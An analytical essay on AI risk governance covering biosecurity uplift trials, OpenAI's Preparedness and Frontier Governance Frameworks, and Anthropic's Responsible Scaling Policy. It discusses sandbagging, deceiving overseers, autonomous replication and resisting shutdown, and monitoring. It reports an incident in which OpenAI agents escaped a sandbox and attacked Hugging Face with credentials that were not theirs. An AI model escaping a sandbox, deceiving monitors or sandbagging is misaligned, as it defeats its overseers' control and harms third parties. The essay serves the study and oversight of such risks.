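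According to the certification company AI CERTs, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made with the internet alone. Plans made with one model scored 0.12 points higher and plans made with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but chance could easily explain both differences. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack.

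RAND's teams had more time than OpenAI's five-hour sessions allowed and could work together, as real plotters might. But the scores were sensitive to who was in each team. The highest score went to a team that focused on getting around the models' safeguards. Its score could reflect the team's own skill or how much a model can help people who know how to use it.

Both studies measured what people could write down. OpenAI's participants found step-by-step information about dangerous organisms more easily than the company had expected. Since biological attacks are nonetheless rare, OpenAI inferred that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information. Researchers soon began to study laboratory work as well. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Los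 Alamos National Laboratory of how GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, could help people with standard biological tasks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

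Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators told them the goal of each task and left them to find a method and choose materials. Both groups received safety training and four hours of training on how to use AI models, but no other instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

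The investigators had publicly registered their main measure in advance. It was the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The published percentages and ratios translate into these numbers of people:

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) |
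|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where more people succeeded and did so about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a lead that large in the success rate about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the other. But the investigators tested four tasks separately and, unlike OpenAI, did not tighten the limit to allow for this. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result nearly one time in five.

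The investigators also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. This is probably the trial's best evidence that AI helped, although the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four.

Several things seem to have limited how much the models helped. They gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA assembly, which novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

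The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the developers of the tested models, paid for part of the work. That is a reason to examine a reassuring result more carefully, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The investigators lowered the standard for virus production after the sessions ended but before they knew who was in which group.

### What so few successes can show

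The main result depends on only nine people who finished, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had more finishers than the internet group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. At the top of that range, AI would enable about seven more novices in every 100 to finish, roughly doubling the internet group's rate.

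Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. The experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Because so few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 15 to 52.

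The pooled calculation was not part of the original plan and depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are, but it is still the most informative number in the trial. Based on it, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely for novices and models like those tested.

A study in which nobody succeeds can look even more reassuring. Suppose 30 volunteers use a model to attempt a harmless substitute for making a weapon, and all of them fail. If each volunteer has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that fits the result at the 95% level, a statistician sets this expression equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

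*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 30 volunteers, the upper bound is about 3/30, or 10%. The true rate may be much lower, but 30 failures are too few to establish that. If 1,000 people with bad intentions had the same chance as the volunteers, a 10% rate would mean about 100 successes.

Bigger trials reduce the upper bound on the success rate slowly. If 77 people tried and none succeeded, the bound would be 3.9%. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people, all of whom failed. If each had up to 156 hours of laboratory time, as in the 2025 trial, the total would be up to 468,000 hours.

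This shortcut works only when nobody succeeds. Four successes in 77 are consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. The shortcut also describes only one group's success rate, so investigators still need a comparison group to work out how much of that rate is due to AI. In the 2025 trial, five people succeeded without any AI, so even proof that AI adds nothing would not have shown that novices are harmless.

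Success in the trial also fell far short of making a weapon, because the investigators supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. But an attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks or be better at using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. By February 2026, the month they published it, Anthropic had issued a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, three versions after the Opus 4 model that participants started with. The trial can't show how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help.

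### How OpenAI and Anthropic rated their models

Developers had to make decisions before those results existed. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "High" level for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI uses that level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this decision precautionary and acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High.

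The test results were mixed. On questions about failed virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score. It corrected faulty laboratory protocols better than any earlier OpenAI model, but scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

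Seven outside experts also tried a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and other researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could delay even someone with some experience by months. This fits what happened in the laboratory trial, which was still running at the time.

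OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements together could cause a model to exceed it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said he could not be sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. He added that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", Fortune (2025) reported.

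An outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, judged that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If the two were about equally capable, the test scores do not explain why only one was rated High. Any precautionary threshold will produce cases like this, but outsiders have little to check when a developer sets the threshold by judgement. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High on the same grounds.

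Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes trials of how much the models could help people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree would count as basic training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and people with far more expertise and money.

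According to the notes, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that they had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5, and later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

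"Treating" a model as having CB-1 capabilities is a decision about safeguards, which a developer can make without a trial in which novices succeed. The tests were also becoming less useful. According to *Section 2*, a companion page to the notes, Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of them, so those tests could not show how much further its abilities went. The policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to fixed thresholds and more to overall judgement.

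Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold as its models were approaching it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text focuses on whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than helping a team that already has experts. A model could now give such a team a lot of help and stay below the threshold, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 in similar terms.

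Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted how much this finding depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat tests that need scarce experts and a model without safeguards.

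### Acting before the trials are conclusive

The best reason to act early is that a missing safeguard could contribute to a pandemic, while an unnecessary one inconveniences some users and the developer can remove it later. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it was not acceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called the rating of ChatGPT agent a significant step.

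Waiting for a trial would also have meant a long delay. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published six months later, and their result was still too uncertain to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

Sceptics can argue that an attacker needs more than information. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argued that a lack of hands-on knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. The 2025 trial supports this argument. Although its investigators provided a working laboratory and removed the models' filters, 73 of the 77 people with AI did not complete the core tasks.

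Safeguards also hinder legitimate science. OpenAI tested the monitor that screens ChatGPT agent's biology conversations on deliberately difficult examples. About 35% of the examples it flagged were harmless, and it missed about 16% of the dangerous ones. The error rates in ordinary use will differ, but biologists who work on vaccines ask many of the same questions as people who intend harm. OpenAI said it was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

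The harder problem is how to end a precautionary rating. A developer that keeps a safeguard until it can rule out a danger may keep it forever, because by the 3/*n* calculation no affordable trial can exclude a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

This evidence supports acting early when the safeguard leaves a model on sale and blocks a narrow set of requests, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's mostly did. It gives much weaker support for withholding a model altogether, since the best trial so far found a modest benefit on most tasks and none on its main measure. Developers could make early safeguards easier to defend by announcing what result would lead them to relax the restrictions. For example, a company might promise to review its filters if a trial of its current model put the upper limit of uplift per task below 1.5. The 2025 trial would not have met that condition, because its upper limit was 2.62.

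## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its test of measurability

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, set limits on several dangers that OpenAI admitted it could not measure well. The second, from 2025, applies the firmest rules only to dangers OpenAI thinks it can test for, and moves others, including models that copy themselves, to a separate list with weaker rules.

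### Four categories and the "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set out four categories of risk for the company to track: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy". The last covered models that act, copy themselves or do AI research on their own. OpenAI meant the four as a minimal set of tripwires, so that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would set off at least one.

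Each category had four levels, from Low to Critical. A model reached Medium for autonomy if, for example, it could complete a varied series of steps and acquire resources such as a rented server. It reached Critical if it could survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI planned to rate every model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

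OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" because the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had barely begun. It adopted them anyway and promised to refine them. A company can therefore commit to stopping at a threshold that nobody yet knows how to measure well, although this leaves it a lot of room to decide whether a model has reached that threshold.

The beta also set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks outside its existing categories. OpenAI thought its list was almost certainly incomplete. It asked its Preparedness team to follow outside research, watch for new kinds of misuse and argue for a new category when the evidence supported one. The team ran a public competition for unusual but plausible dangers, and each of the ten best entries won $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*.

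*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early review, welcomed the document but called parts of it vague. It argued that the Critical thresholds were too high, given how much could be lost if OpenAI got one wrong, and that the framework would work only if the company honoured its spirit.

### The five criteria of version 2

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025. OpenAI now counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category" only if the risk meets five criteria:

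1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: testers can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: at least one plausible scenario would cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
4. *Net new*: nobody could achieve the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker.
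5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

None of these criteria depends on how likely the harm is. A risk is plausible if someone can describe how it would happen, and measurable if someone can test what the model can do. Help with biological weapons meets all five criteria, although there is no accepted estimate of the chance of an attack. A speculative risk can therefore be a Tracked Category if OpenAI can measure the capability behind it.

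The fourth criterion's 2021 baseline makes the test stricter than a comparison with competitors' current models would. If a competitor's model could already help a novice make a weapon, OpenAI would still count the danger as new because nobody had such a model in 2021.

Three capabilities became Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI created "Research Categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. There are five:

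- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, or doing worse in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or sabotaging code
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The second list includes nuclear weapons, so the dangers on it are not all minor. OpenAI explained that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment.

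OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. The beta had rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi doubted that any social response could cope with such a model.

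OpenAI also dropped the workstream on unknown unknowns and did not include this in its list of changes. It still promises to review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant, but it no longer assigns anyone to search for dangers outside them.

### Cyberattacks and self-replication compared

OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, whether or not anyone instructs it to. The definition excludes harm that the model causes using capabilities from a Tracked Category, so a self-copying model that hacked a power grid would come under cybersecurity.

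OpenAI has not gone through its five criteria one by one for either risk, so the comparison below is reconstructed from its definitions and stated reasons.

| Criterion | Cyberattack capability | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A model finds unknown flaws in industrial or military systems, and an attacker exploits them. | Partly. A model could copy itself and earn money, but how it would then kill thousands without hacking or weapons is unclear. |
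| Measurable | Yes. Testers can give the model realistic targets and count how many it breaks into. | Doubtful. Testers can score single steps, but not months of survival against people trying to stop it. |
| Severe | Yes, if the attack disables critical systems. | Yes, by definition. |
| Net new | Yes. Skilled people could already mount such attacks, but not as cheaply or on such a scale. | Yes. Computer worms copied themselves long before 2021, but could not make plans or earn money. |
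| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. People would notice a blackout at once. | Possibly. It depends on whether anyone could find and delete every copy. |

The two risks differ most in measurability and somewhat in plausibility. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its threat models for replication, or accounts of how the ability would lead to harm, were not mature enough for a Tracked Category.

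Cyber capability also has the advantage that outsiders can confirm the results, which they could not do in the same way for a claim that a model would survive for a year on stolen servers. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed the flaws as high severity and began to release fixes.

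But replication can be partly measured. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several of the steps it requires in 2025, and OpenAI had included replication among its thresholds in 2023. OpenAI also accepts fairly loose measurements for self-improvement. A model counts as High in that category if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. No standard test can establish that, so OpenAI has to use its own judgment.

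One sign that a model has reached Critical for self-improvement is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. The company could confirm this only after the acceleration had been under way for some time, so OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, a superhuman AI research agent. If a threshold that depends this much on judgement counts as measurable, OpenAI could probably have written one for replication.

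### What each status commits OpenAI to

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI writes a threat model and sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores count as warning signs. It summarises the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

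If the model is High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how severe harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much residual risk remains. What OpenAI requires at High depends on the category:

| Tracked Category | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
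| Cybersecurity | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

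The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

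For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is rated High in any category, OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

OpenAI promises much less for a Research Category than for a Tracked Category. It will develop the threat model, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It sets no thresholds, does not commit to testing every model, and names no result that would stop a release. The only response it lists for autonomous replication is to make it a Tracked Category. If a model turned out to have this ability, OpenAI would first have to write the thresholds and decide on the safeguards.

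### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last two differ from OpenAI's Tracked Categories. Harmful manipulation covers part of what OpenAI had called persuasion, and loss of control overlaps with several Research Categories.

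The two frameworks also use different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its threshold for deaths is at least 20 times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, and its financial threshold is at least 100 times lower. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 200 people would count as severe under the governance framework but probably not under the Preparedness Framework.

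The Preparedness Framework is broader in that its definition includes grave injuries and does not specify that the harm must come from a single incident. Suppose criminals used a model in 100 separate attacks that killed 30 people each. The total of 3,000 deaths would reach the Preparedness Framework's older threshold, but no single attack would reach the governance framework's figure of 50. The governance framework might still cover the attacks, since OpenAI gives that figure as an example of severe harm, not its full definition.

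OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below the level of an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting |
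| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI writes that, outside self-improvement, these tiers "remain exploratory" and may change substantially. It does not attach a particular safeguard to any of them. It promises only that, as a general rule for all four risks, it will not release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI also writes that it estimates the probability and severity of loss of control, but gives no figures.

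A model in tier 2 or 3 can, by definition, hide things from its testers, so a clean result might mean that the model is harmless or that it is very good at hiding. As models improve, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that they are harmless. Tests of biological knowledge have a milder form of this problem, because a model can deliberately fail them too. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI responds to such sandbagging by finding a way around it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

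The law has thus led OpenAI to publicly describe a risk that its own criteria had kept off the main list. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so any binding thresholds for misalignment have to be in that framework.

### Whether misalignment falls outside the binding rules

The main objection to requiring measurability is that misalignment is among the hardest risks to measure, so the rules apply least to the dangers people understand least. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that a company needs to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems, which is the purpose of such a framework. ailabwatch's review of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it clearly better than the beta but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment.

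OpenAI gave two reasons for having a separate list. Some capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. For example, a model that deceives its overseers could help with a deadly cyberattack that they would otherwise have stopped.

The second reason is a good one. OpenAI treats misalignment as one way a tracked harm could happen, alongside misuse by a malicious person. On this view, a deceptive model that cannot hack, make weapons or speed up AI research isn't yet able to cause a catastrophe, so the company can concentrate on models that can. The rule is also practical, because it is easier to test whether a model can break into a server than whether it would try to.

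Once a model is High for cybersecurity, misalignment does come under a binding rule. OpenAI must then show that each plausible route to severe harm is closed, using one or more of five arguments:

- the model cannot carry out such tasks alone
- it applies human values consistently, even in new situations
- it follows instructions, including vague ones, that rule out the harm
- people and monitoring systems would detect and stop it
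- it lacks the access it would need.

To support the fourth argument, for example, testers could train an agent to be hostile and see how often the monitors catch it. The beta version had much less on this subject. In it, OpenAI asked for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

But the rule has large gaps. OpenAI does not define "large-scale internal deployment", so it is unclear how many employees or agents could use a High model before the safeguards become compulsory. A model that is High for self-improvement needs only security controls, which mainly keep outsiders from stealing it, although OpenAI lists this category partly because of "new challenges for human control". The table of Research Categories lists a misalignment report for any High model only as a "Potential response". As ailabwatch noted, OpenAI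 also does not specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

The objection is therefore partly right. The binding rules cover misalignment, but only after a model does well enough on a separate capability test. That coverage depends on whether OpenAI measures the capability correctly and in time.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, and attacked Hugging Face. The attack fell far short of severe harm under either of OpenAI's frameworks, but it resembles the governance framework's description of loss of control because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and used credentials that did not belong to them.

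OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The computing power needed for monitoring may also have been a factor. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power required, which gives a company a reason to reserve it for models it already considers dangerous.

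The incident gives the critics some support. The agents' actions would fall under two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, for which OpenAI had set no thresholds. The incident also happened during a sandbox test, which the rules for a High model may not cover because they apply to external release and large-scale internal use.

Pachocki's explanation points to a different weakness, however. The agents did their damage through hacking, which OpenAI has tracked since 2023 and regards as measurable. If the company underestimated the model's abilities, a Tracked Category for misalignment might not have helped, because OpenAI could have underestimated those dangers too. In Version 2, OpenAI warned that any single test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. A company that took this warning seriously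 would have monitored the model even after a reassuring result.

The better lesson is that some safeguards should not depend on an estimate of capability, and OpenAI has started to adopt safeguards of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the incident showed that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools, and believes that developers should train such models without live internet access. It also tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. These measures would apply even to a frontier model that had scored poorly on a hacking test.

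### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Constantin's article, the company's reason was that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

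In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI did not strictly break a commitment, because it had stated an expectation rather than a promise. But the first model to reach the top threshold did so under a version that OpenAI had already called out of date. The old levels are still in use, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November.

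OpenAI has set out parts of its new approach in separate posts. One of these, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be "safety cases", arguments backed by evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

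OpenAI added in its November post that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. These reviews come earlier than most of the High safeguards in version 2. But until OpenAI puts its rules in one document, outsiders cannot easily tell which of the 2025 rules still apply.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, partly because a company can split up a team's work while keeping the team's name. Under the framework's beta version, losing the team would have left nobody to write the monthly risk reports or look for unknown risks. In version 2, OpenAI assigns the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group and company leadership, so a reorganisation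 would not in itself break the rules, though it could reduce the number of people doing the tests.

The clearest sign of what OpenAI may measure next came on 30 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would set common benchmarks with the help of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct pieces the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

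(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers can use it to compare models if they agree on the text and how to divide it. It reflects general ability, so low perplexity does not show whether a model hides its intentions, and OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

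Such a threshold would avoid part of the problem with version 2. A developer that can't measure whether a model has unwanted goals may still be able to measure how often its monitors detect planted misbehaviour. If the monitors often miss it, the developer has a reason to wait, even if no one has shown that the model is misaligned.

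## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind report misalignment risk

No single test measures a model's tendencies. Counting how often monitors miss planted misbehaviour, for example, only shows how well a safeguard works. A developer reporting on misalignment therefore has to argue from several kinds of evidence. It can argue that the model has no harmful tendencies, that the model could not act on any such tendencies unnoticed, or that people and monitoring systems would stop it.

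Anthropic published its first report on misalignment risk in October 2025, as practice for duties it expected to take on later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. In February 2026, the company made these reports a requirement of its frontier safety framework.

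### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the dropped pledge

Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP. The first version, from 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", which matched levels of capability to the safeguards they would need. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral pledge.

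Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It calls its industry recommendations ambitious and says it cannot commit to following them alone, mainly because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

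Critics objected to the change and to what replaced the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among the Anthropic actions he found hard to reconcile with its calls for caution. He also complained that the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal use.

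*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a response in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed safety decisions that had lost Anthropic money. For example, the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay a product without a pledge forcing it to, but it doesn't help outsiders predict when the company will do so again.

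The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that situation, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework. Instead, it made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

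Anthropic replaced the pledge with two new duties to publish. One is a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade its progress toward them in public. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic hopes that announcing them will act as a "forcing function" and get its departments to work together.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals by launching "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can check whether a company has launched a project, but a launch is little evidence that anyone is safer. Anthropic also has more demanding plans, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and having AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by employees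 or other AI systems.

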